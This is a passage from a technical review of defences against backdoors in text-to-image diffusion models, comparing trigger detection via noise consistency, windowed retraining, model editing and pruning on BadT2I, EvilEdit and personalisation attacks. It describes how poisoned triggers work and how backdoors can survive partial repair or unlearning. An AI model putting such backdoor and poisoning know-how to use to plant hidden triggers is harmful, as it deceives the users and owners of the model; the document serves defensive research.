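TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, which measures how much the model's noise prediction for a prompt $c$ changes from one timestep to the next:

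$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\left(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\right)$$

The model's predictions at neighbouring timesteps stay close for a clean prompt but differ sharply during part of the generation process for a triggered one. To set a threshold, the defender runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of TNC at each timestep. A prompt is suspicious if its TNC exceeds $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$ at any timestep checked. The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least, because tiny fluctuations at stable timesteps would otherwise cause false alarms.

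The check covers the first 30 of the 50 sampling steps (60%). The repair window runs from step 1 to the last step that exceeds the threshold. If a prompt exceeds it at steps 4 and 9, the window is steps 1 to 9.

In the tests, the repair window covered the first 20% of generation for the two BadT2I backdoors and the first 60%, the full range that the detector checks, for EvilEdit and the personalisation attack. For the latter two attacks, limiting the repair to a window therefore excludes only the last 40% of generation.

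An attack experiment supports leaving out the timesteps at the end of generation. When *Backdoor Sentinel* trained BadT2I backdoors only on those timesteps (0 to 400), the trigger never produced the patch. Training on timesteps 400 to 1,000 gave an ASR of 100%. At least with this attack, then, an attacker could not hide a backdoor in the unchecked timesteps.

Work on removing ordinary concepts also points to the earlier steps, but places the window differently. *SPARE* (2026), a concept-removal method, swaps the prompt partway through generation as a test, and finds that changing "green apple" to "red apple" after the first few steps no longer changes the colour. *GRACE* (2026), another concept-removal method, trains on timesteps 400 to 800. It skips the noisiest fifth because those states contain little meaning, yet that is the fifth where TNC-Detox repairs BadT2I. The goals differ, since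 TNC-Detox is removing a corner patch, which is a feature of layout rather than meaning. A defender could check a window with the prompt-swapping test, by removing the trigger at different steps and noting when the target still appears.

It is less certain how reliably noise predictions reveal the window. *Backdoor Sentinel* reports detection accuracies of 94% and 91% for the two BadT2I triggers, but only 74% for EvilEdit and 75% for the personalisation attack. When Li and colleagues tested their own detector in September 2026, it scored 58.7% on BadT2I using only noise features. With all its features, it separated triggered prompts from clean ones best in the middle of the process (steps 16 to 30 of 50) and worst in the first 15 steps.

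Li and colleagues reduce each noise prediction to a few summary numbers, such as its size and variance, which could hide a jump confined to one corner of the image. TNC compares the full predictions. This difference may explain the gap, but nobody has run both measures on the same models and prompts.

TNC also depends on the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. The detector performed much worse when its clean statistics came from a different scale, so a defender needs a separate set of statistics for each scale.

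### Fifty training steps inside the window

TNC-Detox has a language model write 100 longer versions of the flagged prompt by adding text before or after it. For example, the model might add a rainy window and a sleeping cat to "A cup of latte on a wooden table". Every version contains the whole original prompt and therefore the trigger, which TNC-Detox does not try to locate.

For each version, a trusted clean model generates a reference image and the backdoored model generates a poisoned one. Training then adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images, giving $x_t^{\text{ref}}$ and $x_t^{\text{poi}}$, at a timestep drawn from the window. The loss is

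$$L=\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{ref}},t,c)-\epsilon\right\|^2+\lambda\cos\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{ref}},t,c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\text{poi}},t,c)\right)$$

The squared error is the ordinary training loss applied to captions that contain the trigger, and it trains the model to produce a normal image in response to them. Zhai and colleagues had already found that such training quickly removes a BadT2I backdoor when the trigger is in the right place.

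The cosine term, with $\lambda=0.1$, pushes the model's predictions for the two images apart. Since both images contain the same noise, a perfect noise predictor would return $\epsilon$ for both, and the cosine would be 1. Lowering the cosine therefore trains the model to mispredict the noise in the attacker's images, so that it can no longer denoise them towards the target. *Backdoor Sentinel* acknowledges that this term disrupts the backdoor's path without restoring the right content, and that some loss of quality is expected.

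Training takes 50 steps with two examples each, so it uses each of the 100 prompts about once. The repair takes about three minutes on one A100 GPU. The ASR was zero with anywhere from 10 to 200 prompts. More prompts improved trigger FID, but the gains had mostly levelled off by 200.

### What the window saves

The table compares the full method with two variants on Stable Diffusion v1.4. One variant drops the cosine term, and the other trains on all timesteps for the same 50 steps.

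| Attack | ASR, no cosine term | ASR, all timesteps | ASR, full method | Clean FID, no cosine term | Clean FID, all timesteps | Clean FID, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 44% | 43% | 0% | 44.16 | 43.15 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 54% | 42% | 0% | 43.84 | 44.73 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 19% | 10% | 4% | 40.70 | 48.14 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation | 40% | 24% | 2% | 39.35 | 37.88 | 35.11 |

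The full method removes far more of the backdoor than either variant, but it does not always harm clean images less. On both BadT2I models, training on all timesteps gave a slightly better clean FID, though the backdoor still worked more than 40% of the time.

Image quality should be compared at equal ASR. On the sentence trigger, fine-tuning on all timesteps took 200 training steps to bring the ASR down to nearly the level that fine-tuning on a window of timesteps reached in 50. Clean FID, which was 41.19 for the unrepaired model, rose by 9.4 points to 50.62 with all timesteps and by 5.4 points to 46.62 with the window.

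The step counts suggest why. When training draws timesteps evenly from the whole process, about 40 of 200 steps fall in a window that covers 20% of it, close to the 50 steps that TNC-Detox runs there. The other 160 change the model at timesteps where the backdoor has little effect, and those changes still affect ordinary images. By the same reasoning, the saving should be much smaller for a 60% window, but the comparison at equal ASR covers only the sentence trigger, which has a 20% window.

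Concentrating the changes in the early steps has its own risk. *Set You Straight* (2025) criticises concept-removal methods for neglecting how fine-tuning affects the model's early predictions, and warns that the resulting images may stop looking natural.

### How mild is the cost?

*Backdoor Sentinel* describes the loss of quality as mild and reports that the repair stops 98.5% of triggered prompts from producing the target. The 98.5% includes prompts that already failed to produce it before the repair. The repair lowered average ASR from 84.9% to 1.5%, far below the ASR after UCE or REFACT in the same test. Trigger FID also improved on every attack.

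| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Trigger FID before | Trigger FID after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 54.41 | 46.26 | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 56.29 | 49.63 | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 134.46 | 60.09 | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation | 92.9% | 2% | 179.13 | 36.01 | 54.80 | 35.11 |
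| Average | 84.9% | 1.5% | 106.07 | 47.99 | 42.89 | 42.40 |

Clean FID got worse on three of the four attacks, rising by 11%, 13% and 22%, which took the average for those three from 38.9 to 44.8. The average across all four fell from 42.89 to 42.40 only because the personalisation model improved by almost 20 points.

That improvement probably has little to do with removing the backdoor. The attacker's fine-tuning had moved the model's ordinary images away from those of Stable Diffusion v1.4. Clean FID measures the distance to images from a clean model, and the repair reduces that distance by training on images from a clean copy of v1.4. Both variants of the method also improved clean FID on this model by more than 15 points, although they left much more of the backdoor in place.

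The other three rows are more relevant to an owner whose backdoored model still makes good ordinary images. The damage in those rows is much smaller than in UCE's worst results, and the fall in trigger FID suggests that the dogs EvilEdit had replaced largely return, which UCE did not achieve.

Other checks found little harm. *Backdoor Sentinel* prompted the repaired invisible-character model for pictures in well-known styles and used a vision-language model to judge whether each picture showed the style. The share that did fell from 94% to 91% for Van Gogh, from 82% to 80% for Picasso and from 64% to 61% for Japanese woodblock prints. Repeating the invisible character up to five times in a prompt revived the backdoor in only about 0.1% of images.

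### Results on SDXL

*Backdoor Sentinel* repeated the repair on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.4, without testing other repairs for comparison.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Trigger FID before | Trigger FID after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 127.80 | 66.14 | 58.50 | 64.85 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 130.39 | 68.86 | 63.64 | 65.18 |
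| EvilEdit | 65.1% | 5.5% | 108.48 | 69.34 | 58.84 | 62.28 |
| Personalisation | 98.6% | 2.5% | 178.65 | 65.46 | 60.98 | 61.04 |

Removal works about as well as it does on the smaller model. This time, clean FID rises for all four attacks, by 0.06 to 6.35 points, and the average goes from 60.5 to 63.3.

These scores are hard to interpret because the SDXL tests keep Stable Diffusion v1.4 as the clean baseline. If FID compares SDXL's images with those of v1.4, even an undamaged SDXL would score far from zero because the two models produce different images. A repair that made SDXL's images more like v1.4's would then lower the FID, so the score could improve even if SDXL lost the qualities its owner cares about most.

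### Why repair a model when a clean one exists?

TNC-Detox needs a clean model to produce its reference images. In the main tests, this is the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model the attacker started from. A defender who has the original could use it instead of the backdoored copy, which would remove the backdoor with certainty and with no loss of image quality.

*Backdoor Sentinel* answers that the repair treats the clean model as a black box, using only its images and not its weights or internal states. The reference could therefore be a model that the defender can query but not download. For instance, a company with its own image service could in principle repair and keep its own model using reference images from another company's service.

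This answer explains why a defender might be unable to swap models, but it does not show that the repair preserves what made the defender's model worth keeping. A company usually keeps its own model because that model has learned something the public one lacks, such as the company's products or a house style. The BadT2I and EvilEdit models in the tests have no such extra training, since they are v1.4 plus a backdoor. A model with legitimate extra training might lose some of what it learned when it trains on v1.4's images, and an FID measured against v1.4 would record the loss as an improvement, as it probably did with the personalisation model.

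Researchers could settle this by planting a backdoor in a model with useful extra training, repairing it with reference images from an unrelated model, and checking whether the extra abilities survive. The SDXL experiment comes closest because its reference model, v1.4, is older and smaller, but it does not test any ability that SDXL has and v1.4 lacks.

For some backdoors, a defender could combine the two approaches and avoid needing the clean model. If a localisation method finds a trigger that adds no meaning, such as an invisible character, the poisoned model can generate the reference images from the prompt without the trigger, as in Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues' distillation. Training could then be limited to the repair window. Those reference images would also reflect the owner's later training. Removing an EvilEdit backdoor would still require an outside reference.

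## The costs of pruning, editing and retraining side by side

No published study appears to have pruned, edited and retrained copies of the same backdoored model. Researchers have tested trigger-guided pruning and Elijah mainly on small unconditional models with noise triggers. They have tested editing and TNC-Detox, which retrains the model only at certain timesteps, on Stable Diffusion with text triggers. The table gives each result in the unit its researchers used.

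| | Diff-Cleanse | UCE | REFACT | Elijah | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Pruning | Editing | Editing | Retraining | Retraining |
| What it changes | Deletes 1–2% of channels, then fine-tunes the rest | Rewrites $W_K$ and $W_V$ | Rewrites one matrix in the text encoder | Adjusts the network's weights | Adjusts the network's weights |
| What the defender needs | Reconstructed trigger, generated images | Trigger's wording | Trigger's wording | Reconstructed trigger, real or generated images | One flagged prompt, a timestep window, a clean model |
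| Time | About 45 minutes | 5 seconds | 63 seconds | Up to 5 epochs on 10% of the data | 3 minutes |
| Tested on | Small models, noise triggers | Stable Diffusion v1.4, text triggers | Stable Diffusion v1.4, text triggers | Small models, noise triggers | Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SDXL, text triggers |
| ASR | Change of −0.78 to −1.00 | 0.1–91% left, average 23% | 0.5–82% left, average 49% | Relative change of −0.96 to −1.00 | 0–4% left, average 1.5% |
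| Clean FID | Up 2.76 to 4.05 points | Up 5.48 to 89.23 points | Changes of −0.05 to +0.48 points | Relative change of −0.31 to +0.17 | Up 4.25 to 8.08 points on three attacks, down 19.69 on the fourth |
| Comparable with | Elijah, roughly | REFACT, TNC-Detox | UCE, TNC-Detox | Diff-Cleanse, roughly | UCE, REFACT |

The ASR and FID figures for UCE, REFACT and TNC-Detox are *Backdoor Sentinel*'s results on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

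Computing time matters little when choosing a method, because even Diff-Cleanse takes far less time than training a new model. The editing times exclude the search for the trigger, and it is unclear whether TNC-Detox's three minutes include generating its 200 training images.

The methods differ in what the defender needs. Truong and Le found that Elijah's trigger search often fails when the attacker poisoned little of the data or chose a complex trigger. However, An and colleagues removed BadDiffusion backdoors planted with 5% poisoned data, so a low poisoning rate does not always prevent repair. UCE and REFACT need the exact words of the trigger. TNC-Detox does not, but it needs a clean model to imitate and a detector to choose the timesteps. *Backdoor Sentinel* has an outside auditor detect the backdoor from logs of the model's noise predictions, without seeing the weights. The owner then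 repairs the model.

### Three repairs on the same Stable Diffusion models

*Backdoor Sentinel* ran UCE, REFACT and TNC-Detox on the same backdoored models with the same prompts, judges and reference images, so their results can be compared directly. Each cell gives the ASR after repair and the change in clean FID.

| Attack | UCE | REFACT | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 0.8%, +89.23 | 0.5%, +0.12 | 0%, +4.25 |
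| BadT2I, sentence | 0.1%, +5.48 | 74.5%, −0.01 | 0%, +5.43 |
| EvilEdit | 0.6%, +76.12 | 37.3%, +0.48 | 4%, +8.08 |
| Personalisation | 91.4%, +18.47 | 81.7%, −0.05 | 2%, −19.69 |

Only TNC-Detox works against all four attacks, but it does not always preserve image quality best. Against the invisible character, REFACT did about as well as TNC-Detox, since 500 prompts cannot reliably separate an ASR of 0.5% from zero, and it left clean FID almost unchanged. Against the sentence trigger, UCE and TNC-Detox are level on both ASR and clean FID. A defender who has found a single-character trigger should therefore try REFACT first, which also doesn't need a clean model.

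Against EvilEdit, UCE reaches a lower ASR than TNC-Detox (0.6% versus 4%), but it worsens clean FID about nine times as much. REFACT preserves image quality but leaves most of the backdoor in place. TNC-Detox is the clear choice for an owner who can accept an ASR of 4%. Each method ran at only one setting, so the table does not show how much TNC-Detox would worsen FID if it were tuned to reach 0.6%.

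The choice of judge affects these ASRs. *Backdoor Sentinel* used BadT2I's own classifiers for the two BadT2I models and a ViT classifier for the other two. In *BackdoorDM*'s test, a ViT counted fewer successes than GPT-4o on EvilEdit. If that ratio held after repair, TNC-Detox's 4% would be closer to 7%. The ranking would change little, because the same judge scored all three methods on each attack.

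### Pruning and retraining on small models

Diff-Cleanse and Elijah were tested against the same kinds of attack on the same kinds of model. Jiang and colleagues give rises in points, whereas Elijah's results are relative. The table converts the points to relative rises using starting scores from Chou and colleagues' BadDiffusion models (with 10% poisoned data for CIFAR-10) and from a VillanDiffusion model in *BackdoorDM*.

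| Attack | Model | Borrowed starting FID | Relative rise, Diff-Cleanse | Relative rise, Elijah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 7.4–11.0 | 0.32–0.47 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion | CelebA-HQ faces | 7.25–7.51 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.10 |
| VillanDiffusion | CIFAR-10, fast samplers | 13.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Retraining seems to harm image quality less than pruning does on the BadDiffusion models and about as much on the VillanDiffusion ones. Elijah's relative rise of 0.00 would also be zero in points, so the choice of unit cannot explain the gap on the BadDiffusion models. An and colleagues used small samples, which may make Elijah's relative rises look too low, but even a true rise of 0.20 on the face models would be less than half of Diff-Cleanse's.

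The borrowed scores are the weak point of the comparison. Jiang and colleagues' averages include heavily poisoned models, which can start with much worse FIDs. If their CIFAR-10 models had started at an average FID of 35, a rise of 3.50 would be a relative change of only 0.10. The difference of 0.03 on VillanDiffusion is also not meaningful, because it is far smaller than the scatter in An and colleagues' results.

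### Why the small-model figures do not carry over

Diff-Cleanse raised FID by 3.50 points on BadDiffusion models, and TNC-Detox raised it by 4.25 points on the invisible-character model. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because the first FID measures distance from real photographs, while the second measures distance from a clean model's images and has a larger sampling error.

A repair that leaves FID unchanged on both kinds of model could still damage a text-to-image model more, since that model can also lose some of its ability to follow prompts. ASR is also hard to compare, because most of the small-model tests check for a near-exact copy of one image, while the text-to-image tests use a classifier to recognise a patch or an animal.

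*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* tests pruning on Stable Diffusion, but its defender pruned without any knowledge of the trigger, so the result is not a fair substitute for a test of trigger-guided pruning. Trigger-guided pruning did better than Diff-Pruning on the small models, and it might also do better on Stable Diffusion if someone adapted it to text triggers.

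### Attempts at a common test

*BackdoorDM* aims to make such comparisons fair. The published version covers nine attacks and four defences. The first version tests Elijah and T2IShield but no pruning method. For both defences, it reports the change in FID and the change in MSE from the attacker's fixed image. The MSE change should be positive when a repair works.

One of these two defences handles noise triggers and the other handles text triggers. A shared benchmark can score both in the same units, but each score still depends on a different attack.

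T2IShield's results in the object-replacement test show why a benchmark has to report clean quality. Applying the reported changes to GPT-4o's scores for the unrepaired models brings both ASR and ACC to zero. ACC is the share of a clean prompt's content that appears in the image. A model that draws none of the content in its prompts cannot draw the attacker's cat, so the fall in ASR is no evidence that the edit removed the backdoor.

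An ACC of exactly zero is also suspicious. GPT-4o would have to answer no to every question about every clean image, as expected if the model produced only noise or blank pictures. REFACT barely changed clean FID in *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, and even UCE's worst edit there did not obviously destroy the model. Either the edit failed badly in BackdoorDM's setting or something went wrong in the scoring, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which.

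The closest thing to a common test bed is *eval-unlearn* (2026), a software framework from research on removing ordinary concepts. It runs fine-tuning and closed-form editing methods, among others, on one base model. Its nine metrics cover how thoroughly a concept is removed, whether adversarial prompts can bring it back, image quality and how well other concepts are preserved. A public leaderboard records every method's settings. The framework was built because researchers had evaluated these methods on different datasets, metrics and settings, which makes reliable comparison difficult. Backdoor repair has the same problem.

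Researchers can add methods and metrics to *eval-unlearn* without changing its core code, so they could in principle use it to compare backdoor removal methods. They would need to supply a set of backdoored models, a pruning method and a metric that uses the real trigger. They would also have to decide whether to give every method the true trigger, which would isolate the loss of image quality caused by the repair itself, or to make each method find the trigger, as a defender would have to.

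### Do all three repairs badly damage quality?

According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, pruning, model editing and retraining can partially eliminate backdoors, but they "exert a substantial impact on the model structure" and so significantly degrade generation quality. The paper uses this claim as part of the justification for its new method. Published results support the claim for some methods and contradict it for others.

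Of the three methods, only pruning changes the model's architecture. Diff-Cleanse deletes 1 to 2% of the channels, which removes roughly 2 to 4% of the weights in a typical convolution because the layer loses both input and output channels. Some of the small add-on files that users train for a public model would no longer fit the pruned model, because they are made for matrices of the original size. FID does not measure this incompatibility.

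Editing and retraining leave every matrix the same size, but how much they change the weights varies widely between methods and does not predict the damage to image quality. UCE rewrites the same matrices as EvilEdit, about 2% of the parameters, and caused the largest rises in clean FID. Elijah adjusts weights throughout the network and changed FID by 3% on average. TNC-Detox trains only on certain timesteps, but *Backdoor Sentinel* describes no limit on which weights this training changes.

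The claim about quality fits UCE, which raised clean FID by more than 18 points on three of four models, but not REFACT, which never raised it by more than half a point in the same tests. But REFACT left most of the backdoor in place on three of the models. Elijah reduced image quality only slightly on average on small models, although An and colleagues saw larger FID rises on some of them. Diff-Cleanse falls in between, raising FID by 3 to 4 points, which could be substantial for a model that started with a good score.

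Elijah removed noise backdoors completely from every group of models except the score-based ones, and Diff-Cleanse removed them completely when Jiang and colleagues pruned enough channels. "Partially eliminate" is therefore also too broad, although it describes the editing results.

TNC-Detox is itself a form of retraining, and *Backdoor Sentinel* calls its cost mild. An ablation in the same paper shows that the damage depends on how much of the generation process the repair window covers. Wider windows worsened both clean and trigger FID and raised the ASR.

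The abstract of *Backdoor Sentinel* makes a more defensible version of the claim, that existing methods face a dilemma between removing the backdoor and preserving image quality. On EvilEdit, for example, UCE removed the backdoor but greatly reduced image quality, while REFACT preserved quality but did not remove the backdoor. However, REFACT avoided this problem with the invisible-character trigger, so the dilemma does not arise with every trigger.

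### The study cited for the claim

*Backdoor Sentinel* cites one source for the loss of quality, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper titled *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*. In it, Huang, Xiong and colleagues studied whether a backdoor can bring back a concept that the model's owner has removed. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL on partly poisoned data, then removed either Van Gogh's style or dogs with one of three unlearning methods. ESD and EraseDiff fine-tune the model, while RECE uses a closed-form edit, as UCE does.

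The study does not test pruning, Elijah, UCE or REFACT, and it does not report FID. Its closest measure of quality is benign accuracy, the share of clean prompts for which the model generates the right content. After unlearning, benign accuracy ranged from 56 to 83% on the models with Huang and colleagues' backdoor. The study does not report benign accuracy for these models before unlearning, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall unlearning caused. It therefore provides no evidence that pruning, editing and retraining substantially degrade quality.

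In all four combinations of model and concept, the trigger was least able to restore the concept after RECE, which also had the lowest benign accuracy. On Stable Diffusion v1.5 with dogs, for instance, the trigger restored the concept 23% of the time after RECE and 55% after ESD, while benign accuracy was 58% after RECE and 74% after ESD. These results are consistent with the idea that more thorough removal reduces quality more, but they cannot establish it because the three methods differ in many other ways.

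### What a residue adds to the price

Huang and colleagues mainly found that unlearning can leave a residue of the removed content. Without the trigger, the unlearning appeared to work, and the models avoided Van Gogh's style in 82 to 96% of cases. With the trigger, the style returned in 72 to 91%. The results for dogs were weaker. After RECE, SDXL produced dogs in about 24% of cases without the trigger and 16% with it, so the trigger did not make dogs more likely.

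Longer unlearning weakened the backdoor but did not always remove it. When Huang and colleagues ran ESD for up to 1,000 epochs, the ASR fell quickly at first and then slowly, and in some settings it stayed above 50%. They measured only the ASR in this experiment, so the effect of the extra epochs on image quality is unknown.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They define the residual influence of the poisoned data as

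$$\Delta_\tau = L(\tilde x;\theta_u)-L(\tilde x;\hat\theta)$$

where $\tilde x$ is a triggered input, $\hat\theta$ the poisoned model and $\theta_u$ the same model after unlearning. They derive upper and lower bounds on the size of $\Delta_\tau$ and interpret a larger value as a stronger attack. But if unlearning changed nothing, the two losses would be equal and $\Delta_\tau$ would be zero, with the backdoor fully intact. A large value means that unlearning changed the response to the trigger a great deal, which is closer to the opposite of a residue.

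On triggered inputs, the poisoned model's noise predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.978 with those of the unlearned model and 0.854 with those of a model that never saw the poisoned data. This is consistent with some of the backdoor remaining after unlearning, but a lightly modified copy of a model would usually resemble the original more than a separately fine-tuned model does.

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) also examines how backdoors compromise concept erasure. Neither study's success rates apply to backdoor repair, which targets the trigger, because concept unlearning targets only the content. The rates matter most to a defender who tries to stop a backdoor by erasing the content it produces.

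Repairs aimed at the trigger can also leave part of a backdoor in place. An and colleagues found a second trigger after a short repair, and REFACT does not remove the U-Net backdoor. If removing the rest takes more training or a larger edit, the cost of full removal is higher than the published cost of the repair.

*Backdoor Sentinel* compares windowed and all-timestep training on the sentence trigger, and its scores after 50, 100 and 200 steps show how quickly image quality can fall.

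| Training | Steps | ASR | Clean FID | Rise in clean FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 41.19 | |
| All timesteps | 50 | 41.8% | 44.73 | 3.54 |
| All timesteps | 100 | 5.2% | 46.96 | 5.77 |
| All timesteps | 200 | 0.3% | 50.62 | 9.43 |
| Repair window only | 50 | 0% | 46.62 | 5.43 |

The first 100 steps lowered the ASR by 95 percentage points and raised clean FID by 5.77 points. The next 100 lowered the ASR by only 5 points and raised clean FID by another 3.66. A paper that stopped at an ASR of 5% would therefore report about 40% less increase in FID than one that continued to 0.3%. The repair window avoided the further increase, so removing the last few points of ASR need not degrade images this much. These figures come from a single model, and nobody has published a similar series for UCE, REFACT, Elijah or Diff-Cleanse.

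A repaired model with an ASR near zero may still contain part of the backdoor, because the ASR covers only the trigger that the tester used. *Backdoor Sentinel* also checks temporal noise consistency, the signal that its detector relies on. After repair, this signal looked the same for clean and triggered prompts on all the attacks tested. The check would reveal a backdoor that still disturbed generation without producing the target, but it used the attackers' original triggers, so it would miss a backdoor that responded to a different phrase. A stronger test would search the repaired model for new triggers, continue the repair until the search found none, and only then measure clean FID.
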